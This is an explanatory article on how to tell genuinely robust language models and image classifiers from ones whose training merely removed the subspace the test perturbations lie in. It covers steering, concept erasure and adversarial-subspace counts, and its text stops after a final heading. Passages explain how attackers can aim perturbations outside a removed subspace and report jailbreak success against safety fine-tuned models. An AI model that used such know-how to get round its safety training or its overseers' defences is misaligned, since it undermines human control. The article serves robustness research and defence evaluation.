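# Telling genuine adversarial robustness from subspace removal in neural networks

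## What does it mean for a network to resist a perturbation of its activations?

A neural network is adversarially robust if its output stays correct when its computation is deliberately disturbed. In work on image classifiers, the disturbance is usually a small change to the pixels. With language models, researchers can also alter the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, and some train models to withstand such alterations. A model that passes a test with these alterations may be robust. Alternatively, training may have stopped it from using the part of its activation space where the test disturbances lie, so that they no longer affect its output. Both models can get the same score, but an attacker who tries a different disturbance might well succeed against the second model and would still fail against the robust one.

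### Activations, directions and concept vectors

A network processes its input in layers, and the activation at a layer is the vector of numbers the network computes there for an input or, in a language model, for a token (a word or a piece of one). Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each token has a running activation vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. A layer "reads" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding its own result. All communication between layers runs through the stream, so a vector that an experimenter adds reaches later layers by the same route as an earlier layer's output.

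The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A direction is a unit vector in that space, and a subspace is the set of all linear combinations of a few directions. Layers can keep information separate by using different subspaces. According to Elhage and colleagues, an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions, and what it writes stays in place until a later layer deletes it. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, traces features that earlier layers write into small subspaces for later layers to read, including a three-dimensional subspace in GPT-2.

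Many concepts seem to correspond, at least roughly, to directions in this space. The usual way to estimate such a direction is to take a difference in means. The experimenter runs the model on a set of prompts D₁ that involve the concept and a set D₀ that do not, records the activation a(x) for each prompt x at one layer and one token position, and subtracts the averages:

v = mean of a(x) over D₁ − mean of a(x) over D₀

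Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give this formula using harmful and harmless prompts as the two example sets. Differences among the prompts within a set tend to average out, leaving the difference between the sets. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, compute a vector for a concept such as London by subtracting the mean activation for 152 neutral words, such as table, chair and bread, from the activation at the last token of "Tell me about London". They use activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers.

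### Steering and ablation

With a concept vector in hand an experimenter can do two things to an activation h. Steering adds a multiple of the vector:

h' = h + αv

Ablation removes whatever component h already has along the vector, which for a unit vector v means

h' = h − (v·h)v

If h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4). For a subspace of several directions, the ablation formula becomes h' = h − Ph, where the matrix P projects onto the subspace. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) treat steering and ablation as complementary evidence: if adding a direction produces a behaviour, the direction is sufficient for it, and if removing the direction suppresses the behaviour, that suggests it is also necessary.

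The coefficient α means different things in different papers. Fonseca Rivera and Africa keep their vectors at the length the subtraction produces, so α = 1 adds the London vector at its original length. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) first divides each vector by its length. A strength of 4 in one study is therefore not comparable to a strength of 4 in another. It is better to compare the norm of the whole added vector, ‖αv‖, preferably alongside the norm of the activation it is added to.

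### Perturbed inputs and perturbed activations

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the two kinds of attack side by side. Split the network into its early layers f, which turn an input x into an activation, and its remaining layers g, which turn the activation into an output. Let L be a loss that grows as the output departs from the correct answer y, and let δ be the perturbation, with norm at most ε. The attacker looks for

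- on the input: the maximum over δ of L(g(f(x + δ)), y)
- on the activation: the maximum over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

The two problems differ only in where δ is added, but success or failure in one tells us little about the other. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, found that image classifiers trained to be robust to changed pixels had inner layers that were highly susceptible to small perturbations. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt can produce. Prompts are finite strings from a fixed vocabulary, so the activations they can reach are scattered points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one of these points practically never produces another. They conclude that success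 at steering a model is not, by itself, evidence that some prompt could do the same.

The theorem covers only exact matches, but a prompt can change behaviour in much the same way as a vector without reproducing its activations. Bigelow and colleagues shifted a model's adoption of a persona using both prompt examples and steering, and a simple model that adds the two effects closely predicted the results. A network that withstands every activation perturbation up to ε at a given layer also withstands every input change that shifts that layer's activation by at most ε, because the input affects later layers only through that activation. This guarantee doesn't cover hostile prompts that shift the activation by more than ε.

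### What a robustness claim must name

The claim "the model resists steering" is too vague to test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) holds that a defence must come with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because without one either no experiment could contradict the defence or any experiment trivially could. For activations, a robustness claim must specify the set of perturbations it covers, including the layer and token positions where they are applied; the largest norm allowed (the perturbation budget); and the behaviour that must survive. The claim must then hold for the worst perturbation in the set. For London, such a claim might read: for every vector of norm at most ε, added at layer 28 at the last prompt token, the model answers the user's question as correctly as it does without the vector.

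That is a far stronger claim than "the London vector at α = 4 has no effect", which concerns a single point in a space of thousands of dimensions. Random sampling is not enough to establish it. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, but an attacker who searches for one has better odds. For the same reason, Carlini and colleagues ask for adaptive tests, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence, and regard success against standard attacks alone as very limited evidence.

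The perturbation budget ε is harder to choose for activations than for pixels. A small enough change to a photograph doesn't alter its true class, so the limit on ε has a natural meaning, but activations have no such visible standard. If two prompts need different answers and their activations are a distance d apart, no network can be robust at both with a budget of d/2 or more, because the midpoint would have to yield both answers. A single norm can also mislead because each neuron has its own typical range. Casper and colleagues tried a normalised distance for that reason, but it made no clear difference. They also clipped perturbed activations to the range seen in the current batch, to lower the risk of pushing them into an irrelevant part of the space.

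Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the perturbation causes the behaviour they were aiming for. This is an average over the perturbations they tried, so a low rate doesn't establish how the network responds to the worst case. Worst-case measures are also coarse, because, as *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) points out, an input scores zero whether one permitted perturbation succeeds or nearly all do. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates directly across threat models.

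From here on, a genuinely robust network must behave correctly under every perturbation within the stated budget and still be able to use the concepts involved. The worst-case formula does not include the second condition, but without it a model could pass the London test by losing the concept of London.

### Four explanations of a low attack success rate

Suppose an experimenter asks a model how to bake bread while adding the London vector to its residual stream. In this hypothetical experiment, the model starts talking about London in 80 of 100 answers before defensive training and in 2 of 100 after it. At least four different changes inside the model could explain the drop.

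The first possibility is that the network is genuinely robust. It can still represent London and use that representation, but it answers correctly despite the London vector, perhaps because later layers cancel the disturbance. Asked in plain text which river runs through London, it answers the Thames. A Paris vector also fails to change the answer, as does a vector that an attacker has optimised against the trained model within the budget. Some networks partly resist perturbations without any special training. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered Llama-3.3-70B towards irrelevant topics and found that in 3.8% of responses it broke off, started again and did better on the original question, with the vector still active. That falls well short of the definition, which the other 96.2% of responses would also have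 to meet, but it shows that a network can recover from a perturbation that has clearly taken effect.

Under subspace removal, the model has nothing to recover from, because the added vector has no effect. Training has made the layers after the injection stop responding to the London direction, or has made the network stop carrying it. The model may then have trouble with ordinary questions about London. Or it may handle them well because it reaches the concept through directions the test never touched, in which case a vector along one of those directions could still pull the bread recipe towards London. The figure of 2 in 100 is accurate either way, but it covers much less than it appears to. The next section explains, in terms of geometry, how losing so few directions can produce such a good score.

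The test direction may also no longer match the trained model. The experimenter computed the London vector before training, and training can change which direction represents London. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. After such a rotation, the old London vector would point in an arbitrary direction, while a newly computed one might work as well as before. This overlaps with subspace removal, since a network that now represents London elsewhere may also have stopped reading the old direction. The diagnosis depends on whether a usable London direction still exists.

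A poor estimate of the vector can also cause a mismatch, even without any training. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) reports hundreds of concepts that looked impossible to steer until the experimenters changed which tokens and layers they took the vectors from. A concept can also have more than one working direction. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), models learned that a code name such as "City 12345" stood for a real city such as London. The steering vector that training found for a code name usually pointed in a very different direction from the one obtained by averaging over uses of the real name, but both worked at early layers. Old vectors sometimes still work after a model is fine-tuned. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes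 a vector, computed on a base model, that makes the fine-tuned version backtrack in its reasoning.

Finally, the perturbation may have made the output incoherent. If the recipe becomes repeated syllables, the word London does not appear, and a scorer that checks only for London records a successful defence. Strong steering does this even to undefended models. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), adding difference-in-means vectors at every block of Gemma-2-2B gave a steering score of 0.207 at 4% of the activation norm but 0.017 at 8%, because the text degenerated at the higher strength. A tester who tried only 8% would have wrongly concluded that an ordinary model was almost immune to steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa likewise counted 55% of an untreated model's answers as incoherent at their highest strength.

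How much this distorts the result depends on the scoring rule. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored attacks written in low-resource languages and found a mean success rate of 96.0% by keyword matching, but 2.7% when a language model scored them under stricter instructions. Wang and colleagues count a steering attempt as successful only if the response is coherent and shows the intended behaviour. That rule is sensible for judging an attack, but it counts every garbled answer as a failed attack, so a defender who subtracts the attack success rate from 100 will count garbled answers as successful defences. The bread test therefore needs a separate count of correct recipes, because 40 of the 98 answers that did not mention London might be gibberish. The 58 good answers would still not show whether the network had corrected the disturbance, had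 stopped reading that direction, or had received a vector that no longer meant London.

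## How can removing a subspace look like robustness?

Suppose defensive training uses 32 concept vectors as attacks, and afterwards the model no longer responds to anything in the subspace they span. All 32 vectors and every linear combination of them then fail as attacks, at any strength. If the model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, the training has removed less than 1% of them. The model therefore scores well against these attacks, but the part of any other perturbation that lies outside the subspace still gets through.

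### What a projection does to a perturbation

Let U be a matrix with d rows and k columns, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the trained subspace. The part of an activation h inside that subspace is UUᵀh, and multiplying h by

P = I − UUᵀ

removes it. (The ablation formula given earlier used P for the projection onto the subspace. From here on, P is the removal.) An experimenter now adds αv, where v has length 1. Since P is linear,

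P(h + αv) = Ph + αPv

so αPv is all that remains of the perturbation. To find its length, split v into a part inside the subspace, of length ‖Uᵀv‖, and a part outside it. The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to 1, which gives

‖αPv‖ = α√(1 − ‖Uᵀv‖²)

With d = 4096, k = 32 and α = 4, the formula gives very different results for three kinds of vector:

| Added vector | Share of squared length inside the subspace | Length after removal |
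|---|---|---|
| Trained concept | 1 | 0 |
| Held-out concept (assumed overlap) | 0.64 | 2.4 |
| Random direction | 0.008 on average | about 3.98 |

The squared coordinates of a unit vector sum to 1. A random unit vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so each of its d squared coordinates averages 1/d. Removing k = 32 of d = 4096 dimensions therefore removes k/d of its squared length on average, leaving 99.2%.

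The 0.64 is an assumption, but a large overlap wouldn't be surprising, because Fonseca Rivera and Africa's vectors all use the same neutral average and prompt wording. If training removes the part the vectors share, a Paris vector gets shorter even though Paris never appeared in training.

The vector's length is also only a rough guide to its effect. Suppose the undefended model starts talking about Paris only when the added vector is longer than 3. At 2.4 the vector has no effect, and the test counts this as a complete success on a held-out concept. An attacker could restore the length to 4 by raising α from 4 to about 6.7. That might not restore the effect, because training may have removed the part of the vector that caused it.

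Removal does less to support a claim that covers every perturbation up to a budget ε. It leaves 4,064 dimensions in which a perturbation keeps its full length, so an attacker who knows U can choose a perturbation in those dimensions. For small perturbations δ, the output changes by roughly Jδ, where J is the derivative of the output with respect to the activation. The largest possible change is ε‖J‖ before removal and ε‖JP‖ after it, where ‖·‖ is the greatest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The worst case therefore improves only if the directions to which the output was most sensitive lay inside the trained subspace. Researchers have measured how many such directions image classifiers have.

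### The same result without a projection

Concept ablation fine-tuning applies a projection of this kind during training, but ordinary training can have the same effect without one. If a layer multiplies the activation h by a weight matrix W, then W(Ph) = (WP)h, so changing the weights from W to WP has the same effect as inserting P. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) uses this identity to see which words a classifier relies on after gender information is removed from its input. Training that penalises a model whenever the London vector changes its answer could move the weights from W towards WP. The London component would still be in the residual stream, but later layers would no longer use it.

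In terms of the derivative, this means JU ≈ 0. Any perturbation δ is the sum of UUᵀδ and Pδ. The first part has almost no effect, so Jδ ≈ JPδ, as if the projection were there. In a transformer the match is only approximate, because each layer first rescales the residual stream according to its overall size. A large vector that no layer reads therefore still shrinks everything else in the stream.

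A small derivative is weaker evidence than it looks, because it describes only small perturbations around one activation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of direction. A causally disconnected direction lies in the null space of the later weights (the set of vectors they map to zero), so changing the activation along it doesn't affect the output. A dormant direction has about the same value on all the prompts being compared, but can change the output if activated. Undefended networks have many disconnected directions, because the hidden layer inside an MLP block (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately) is wider than the residual stream it writes to, so its output matrix must map many directions to zero.

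A direction that is inactive on normal prompts is easily mistaken for one that has been removed, but an attacker may still be able to use it. Makelov and colleagues studied a model choosing between two names. They used patching, which replaces the component of an activation along some direction with its value from another prompt. One direction in an MLP layer combined a disconnected part with a dormant part, and patching it cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares this with patching the whole layer, which gave −8%, a small shift the other way. To support a diagnosis of removal, a tester must show that large perturbations fail as well as small ones.

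There is some evidence that ordinary fine-tuning makes networks less sensitive to changes in some inputs but not others. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, trained small transformers on synthetic instructions, then fine-tuned them to output a fixed "null" token whenever an instruction counted as unsafe. They ran similar analyses on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. The weight change acted through a few directions and mostly affected unsafe inputs. The output also became less sensitive to small changes in unsafe inputs and more sensitive to small changes in safe ones. Some of this is expected of a model that has learned to give the same answer to every unsafe request.

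The parallel with JU ≈ 0 is loose. Jain and colleagues measured sensitivity to inputs rather than to an added vector, and the null space in their analysis concerns what the altered layer writes, whereas JU ≈ 0 concerns what later layers read. But they found the weakness the geometry would suggest. Successful attacks produced activations close to those of safe inputs, on which the new weights had very little effect. Against a model trained by direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the attack success rate ranged from 31.5% for one type of simulated jailbreak to 97.2% for another.

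### What a network loses with a subspace

Linear concept erasure removes subspaces on purpose, usually to stop a classifier from relying on gender or race, so it gives some idea of what is lost when a subspace is removed. Iterative null-space projection (INLP), the method in *Null It Out*, trains a linear classifier to predict the concept from a set of vectors, projects out the directions the classifier used, and trains a new classifier on what is left. It repeats this until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.

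Ravfogel and colleagues tested iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on word embeddings (vectors that represent single words), using words with a strong male or female bias. A linear classifier told the two groups apart with 100% accuracy before erasure and 49.3% after 35 rounds. Ten rounds of INLP lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "she" and "he", lowered it only to 80.7%. Removing the directions a person would think to test can leave most of a concept in place.

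*LEACE* (2023), a later paper on least-squares concept erasure, proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. To block linear classifiers, a projection therefore has to make those means equal. This works because a linear score, averaged over a class, equals the score of the class's mean, so classes with equal means also have equal average scores. Under any convex loss, including the usual training losses, a linear classifier then can't do better than ignoring its input. For a concept that is either present or absent, the vector separating the means is the difference-in-means vector that experimenters use for steering. Projecting out that single direction makes the means equal.

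This accounts for a result in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), where one projection based on the means gave protection comparable to 35 rounds of INLP. A classifier's weight vector usually isn't parallel to the difference in means, so each round of INLP leaves some of that difference behind. LEACE makes the smallest edit that equalises the means:

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

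Here μ is the overall mean, and W (no longer a layer's weights) rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions. Q projects onto the part correlated with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that with two classes, this removes at most one direction in the rescaled space.

How much a network loses depends far more on which directions are removed than on how many. *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, at every layer of several language models, removing fewer dimensions per layer than there are part-of-speech tags. In LLaMA 7B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions like those in the example above, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 0.69. In Pythia 12B, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, worse than the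 2.66 from guessing by word frequency alone. Erasing gender did much less damage. A classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies dropped from 79.3% to 77.3% accuracy.

Correlation between the erased concept and the task explains part of the difference. Ravfogel and colleagues erased the author's race from representations of tweets and then classified the tweets' sentiment. When race and sentiment were unrelated in the data, accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets came from one group and 80% of the sad ones from the other, accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. In *MANCE*, Avitan and Goldberg (2026) treat this as the general difficulty of erasure, since one representation encodes many correlated concepts. They try to fix it by keeping each edit within the region that natural activations occupy.

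The guarantee against linear classifiers also has gaps. It concerns averages over a whole dataset, so it may hold for all the biographies together but fail for the nurses alone. It also does not cover non-linear classifiers. After INLP, a network with one hidden layer still recovered the gender bias of words with 85.0% accuracy, though another non-linear classifier did no better than chance. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) blocked particular non-linear classifiers, but the protection did not carry over to different ones. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers a guarantee against non-linear classifiers in general, assuming that the erased representation is independent of the concept and that the original can be perfectly reconstructed from the two together. The later layers of a language model are non-linear, so they may still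 use a concept that no linear classifier can find.

### Asking the model to use the concept

A simple way to test for erasure is to look for its side effects. The activation for "Tell me about London" can be written as h₀ + c, where c is what the word London contributes. If c lies in the removed subspace, then P(h₀ + c) = Ph₀, and later layers receive the same activation as they would if the prompt had named no city. Such a model should therefore do worse on questions about London, whereas a robust model would not. The test also needs scores from before training and scores on cities that weren't used in training, to distinguish a loss specific to London from a general decline.

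The model has to answer the questions in words. Training a classifier on the activations can't replace this, because when JU ≈ 0 the concept may still be present in the stream, where a classifier will find it, even though no later layer uses it. Even when the model does use the concept, the layer where a classifier predicts it best can differ from the layer where erasing it does the most damage. In BERT, an older language model, *LEACE* found that erasing part of speech at a single layer did the most damage at layer 11, although earlier work had found that classifiers predict part of speech best from earlier layers.

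If the model fails on London but still succeeds on other cities, that is good evidence of removal. Success on London is harder to interpret. The model may have already looked up the Thames in its early layers, before the experimenter adds the vector, and so no longer need London. It may also have other directions for London, as described earlier. Makelov and colleagues also mention that normally inactive components may take over when something disturbs the usual route.

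*Testing Concept Ablation Algorithms*, a project page about a small experiment on CLIP (a model trained on images and their captions), reports what looks like redundancy of this kind. The experiment used simple drawings that varied independently in layout, shape and stroke. INLP made it harder for a linear classifier to detect the chosen property, but the network still sorted the drawings correctly, which the page attributes to multiple redundant pathways. A simpler explanation is that INLP may have removed only part of the concept, with no redundant pathways involved. It removed just one dimension here, and by the theorem in LEACE, a property with three values, such as layout or shape, can need two. A second erasure method, which could remove more dimensions, lowered both the classifier's accuracy and the network's own. Under either explanation, the model passes the defender's test while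 part of the concept can still be steered.

### When removal is a legitimate defence

Removing a subspace can also be a legitimate way to make a network robust. Suppose an image classifier's attackers can alter only a narrow border around each picture. Cropping off the border makes the classifier completely robust to them, and if the border never contains anything relevant, cropping doesn't reduce accuracy.

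The same holds for activations. Suppose that every perturbation covered by the claim lies in the subspace, and that nothing useful does. Then Pδ = 0 for each of them, and for any later layers g, however non-linear,

g(P(h + δ)) = g(Ph)

whatever the size of δ. That is a proof, where most defences can offer only a low success rate against the attacks someone thought to try. It also meets both conditions in the earlier definition of genuine robustness. (A model that has only learned JU ≈ 0 gets an approximate version of this.) Removal and robustness are therefore not opposites, and whether removal is good enough depends on its coverage and its cost.

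Removing 32 directions can support the claim that a model resists 32 named concept vectors and their combinations, but not, by itself, the broader claim that it resists steering up to norm ε, because perturbations of that size can point in any direction in the 4,096-dimensional space. If the disturbances come from a natural source, such as a camera, we can estimate how much of them falls inside the subspace, but an attacker who knows the subspace will aim outside it.

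The objection that removing a subspace also removes useful information is hardest to answer for concepts such as harmfulness, which a defender might want to put out of an attacker's reach. A model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, so at least some of that information is useful. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* that erasing harmful concepts without hurting benign behaviour is feasible in linear settings but not in the general non-linear case. They therefore retrain the model on examples that first identify any unsafe concept and then decide how to reply, aiming to simplify the boundary between harmful and benign activations. They report that linear erasure then greatly reduces jailbreak success, including for unfamiliar types of jailbreak, and that performance on mathematics and coding stays strong. If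 this holds up, training can help a defender meet the condition that nothing useful lies in the subspace.

### Flip-direction steering

A recent defence for vision-language models, which answer questions about images, removes an estimated subspace openly and reports coverage and cost separately. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, study cases where a barely visible change to an image, such as a slight shift in exposure, changes the model's answer. They collect pairs of original and altered images for which the answer flips, take the difference between the two activations at the last prompt token, and use a singular value decomposition to find the eight directions that capture most of these differences. While the model writes its answer, they apply

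h' = h − αUUᵀh

which is the projection P when α = 1 and a partial removal when α is smaller. They apply it only while the model is unsure of its next word, starting when the gap between the two most probable tokens falls below 0.3 and stopping once it exceeds 0.7.

Jung and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B with nine combinations of dataset and image change. They scored each method by the harmonic mean of three rates: how often it restored a flipped answer, how often it kept the answer on altered images that had caused no flip, and how often it kept the answer on unaltered images. Their method scored highest in all 18 settings, beating the strongest competitor by 2.8 points on average. It restored between 44% and 67% of flipped answers, but it also changed between 6% and 30% of answers on unaltered images. All these rates measure agreement with the model's original answer,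 whether or not that answer was correct.

Several controls suggest that the choice of directions matters. In one setting, the top eight directions captured 49% to 54% of the squared length of the activation differences, compared with 4.7% for random data of the same size. Another control, run in two settings with Gemma, used a subspace built from image changes that had not flipped the answer. These changes moved the activations about as far as changes that did flip it (an average of 15.6, against 15.2). But the score fell from 73.4 to 61.5 in one setting and from 70.0 to 67.9 in the other.

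Other results fit less well with the idea that the method works by deleting the disturbance. If half of the squared length lies inside the subspace, the formula from the start of this section implies that a full projection leaves about 70% of the typical difference. The authors found almost no correlation between how well a disturbance lined up with the subspace and whether the answer recovered. In the one setting where they varied α, removing half of the component worked better than removing all of it. Steering at every word, rather than only at uncertain ones, lowered the score in all six comparisons, by 1.5 to 9.0 points, so the subspace evidently contains things the model needs.

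The coverage is narrow. The authors calibrate separately for each model, dataset and known type of image change, and they name the lack of a single subspace that works across types as a limitation. Subspaces did transfer fairly well. In twelve comparisons, results were 0.1 to 6.8 points worse with a subspace from a different dataset and a different image change, though the layer and strength were still chosen for the target. This could mean that different disturbances change the model's answers through shared directions, or that the exact directions matter less than the authors suppose.

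Steering with a random eight-dimensional subspace would help decide between these readings, but the paper does not report such a run. On average, a random subspace of that size contains only 0.2% of an activation's squared length in Qwen, so removing it should have almost no effect. Yet the authors note that two estimates of a subspace that agree to within one part in a million can give scores several points apart, because tiny numerical differences determine the next word when two words are almost tied. The method's average lead over the strongest competitor is 2.8 points, and it intervenes at exactly the steps where such near-ties occur.

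## What did work on image classifiers show about adversarial subspaces and false defences?

Researchers have tried to count the directions to which image classifiers are most sensitive. A defence that works by removing directions would have to remove them all. Researchers have also exposed many defences that passed their tests while the network remained easy to fool. In most of this work, the perturbation changes the pixels rather than an inner activation. The projection algebra is the same, with the image as the vector and the number of pixel values as its dimension d.

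### Counting perpendicular attacks

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, estimated the size of the adversarial subspace by fitting as many perpendicular attacks as possible around a single image. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. To a first approximation, adding a perturbation r raises the loss by g·r. Suppose that a rise of γ is enough to make the classifier wrong. A perturbation of length ε at an angle θ to the gradient raises the loss by ε‖g‖cos θ, so it succeeds if

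cos θ ≥ α, where α = γ/(ε‖g‖)

The squared cosines between one vector and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. If k perpendicular perturbations all succeed, each has a cosine of at least α with the gradient, so kα² ≤ 1 and the largest possible k is 1/α² rounded down (or d, if that is smaller). Tramèr and colleagues reached this limit by tilting k perpendicular vectors until they all made the same angle with the gradient. Since γ/‖g‖ is the distance an attacker must move along the gradient to succeed, a budget of five times that distance allows up to 25 perpendicular attacks. The right γ is unknown in advance, so they tried several values and kept the set in which the most perturbations fooled the network.

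They ran this on MNIST, images of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each, and allowed perturbations of length up to 5. On a fully connected network they found an average of 44.28 perpendicular perturbations per image, and over 200 for the most vulnerable images. On average, 24.87 of them also fooled a second, deeper network. A random combination of these perturbations, with length 5, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. Convolutional networks had fewer such directions, 15.18 on average, of which only 2.24 transferred.

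The number of perpendicular attacks can be much larger than the number of directions a defender has to remove, so 44 should not be read as the latter. For example, the output of a two-class linear classifier depends on the image x only through w·x, so removing the single direction w makes every perturbation harmless (and the classifier useless). Yet with a budget of five times the distance to the decision boundary, the construction above still produces 25 perpendicular attacks, because each can have a cosine of 1/5 with w. The count also grows with the square of the budget ε, so under the same approximation, cutting ε from 5 to 1 would leave fewer than two of the 44.

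### How much of the gradient does a subspace capture?

In a real network the gradient changes from image to image, so no single direction corresponds to w. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, therefore ask how much of the gradient a fixed subspace captures across many images. If the subspace captures none of it, small steps within the subspace don't move an image towards the boundary.

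A random k-dimensional subspace captures about √(k/d) of the gradient's length, which is the square root of the k/d average for squared length in the previous section. Dohmatob and colleagues show that the probability of a particular draw capturing a share below √(k/d) − t is at most 2e^(−t²d/2), which shrinks quickly as d grows. With k = 7 and d = 784, the share is about 0.094. An attacker confined to seven random directions would need a perturbation more than ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker's to get the same first-order effect, and a defender who removed those directions would leave 99.6% of the gradient's length.

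A subspace chosen from the gradients themselves can do much better. It is spanned by the k directions that capture the most squared length of the unit gradients across many images, and s is the average share captured. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that this subspace captures less than a fraction α of the gradient's length on at most (1 − s)/(1 − α²) of images. For example, if s = 0.9, at least 87% of images have half or more of their gradient's length inside the subspace. k can be smaller when gradients are more similar across images, and that similarity has to be measured for each network.

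The √(k/d) rule also explains why attacks confined to a random subspace sometimes succeed. Dohmatob and colleagues cite an earlier attack on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs with about 150,000 pixel values each. The attack succeeded over 98.6% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 randomly chosen values. These are about 1% of the dimensions, but they capture roughly a tenth of the gradient's length, which can be enough for an attack to work.

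Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured this over a wide range of subspace sizes. They attacked classifiers on MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), drawing a new random subspace for each image. When they limited the ordinary length of the perturbation, success depended almost entirely on ε√(k/d), so a smaller subspace had the same effect as a smaller budget. Success dropped significantly only when the subspace had fewer than about 10% of the dimensions. A network that no longer responded to a random 90% of its input directions, but otherwise behaved as before, would still leave the attacker with the equivalent of about a third of the original budget. Godfrey and colleagues also note that specially chosen subspaces probably allow higher success rates than random ones of the same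 size.

### Removing seven directions from an attack

A 2026 experiment compares a specially chosen subspace with a random one directly. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, work out the sensitive directions from the network's weights and its response to one image, without computing a gradient with respect to the pixels. Their method relies on the ReLU, the operation between layers that sets negative numbers to zero. For a vector z,

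ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2

Since |z| has the same length as z, a mirror reflection I − 2vvᵀ maps z to |z|, where v is the unit vector along z − |z|. Substituting this into ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2 gives ReLU(z) = (I − vvᵀ)z, so on any given image, each ReLU layer acts like ablating one direction. Multiplying out all the layers splits the network into a fixed part and a part that depends on the image, and the second part responds to at most one input direction per ReLU layer. For the paper's small convolutional network on MNIST, with its pooling layers rewritten as ReLUs, that gives seven directions out of 784, with a different seven for each image.

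Johnson and Rim then attacked the network with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks described below, allowing perturbations up to 10% of the image's length. The attack succeeded on 28.01% of test images. When they projected the seven directions out of each perturbation and tried it again, the success rate fell to 9.20%. When they removed seven random directions instead, the median success rate over five trials was 25.42% (range 25.34% to 25.45%).

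The random control shows that removing just any seven directions would not have the same effect, but it doesn't control for length. Seven random directions contain on average only 0.9% of a perturbation's squared length, so removing them barely shortened the perturbations, whereas removing the chosen seven may have shortened them much more. In the same paper, AutoAttack succeeded on just 11.08% of images with three-quarters of the budget, so losing a quarter of the length could explain most of the drop. Even then, the chosen seven would have to contain about 44% of the squared length, nearly fifty times the random share, which makes the subspace special under either explanation. Shortening each perturbation by the same amount without changing its direction would show whether the direction of the removed part matters as well as its size.

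About a third of the successful attacks still worked after the projection, so Johnson and Rim overstate their result when they conclude that adversarial perturbations lie in this subspace. They also projected only perturbations that AutoAttack had already found and did not search the remaining 777 directions for new ones, so 9.20% is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve there. The seven directions were weak attacks when used one at a time, changing the label of only 0.64% of images at the full budget. At up to three times the budget, they changed 7.79%, compared with 1.88% for random vectors.

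Johnson and Rim also trained networks with a penalty for large responses linked to these directions, recomputing the directions for every image at every training step. At the 10% budget, AutoAttack's success rate fell from 28.01% to 11.06%, even though the attack could use all 784 dimensions. Accuracy on unaltered digits stayed at 99.5%. Training against a few directions can therefore give some protection against perturbations in general, at least when the defender keeps updating the directions as the network changes. Ordinary adversarial training, which searches for a damaging perturbation in 40 gradient steps at each update and trains the network to resist it, did about equally well for budgets up to 1.2% of the image's length. It did much better at 15%, where accuracy under attack was 76.03%, compared with 60.33% for the new method. All these results come from MNIST, on which even undefended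 networks are very accurate, and Johnson and Rim do not claim that the results carry over to larger images.

### What adversarial training changes

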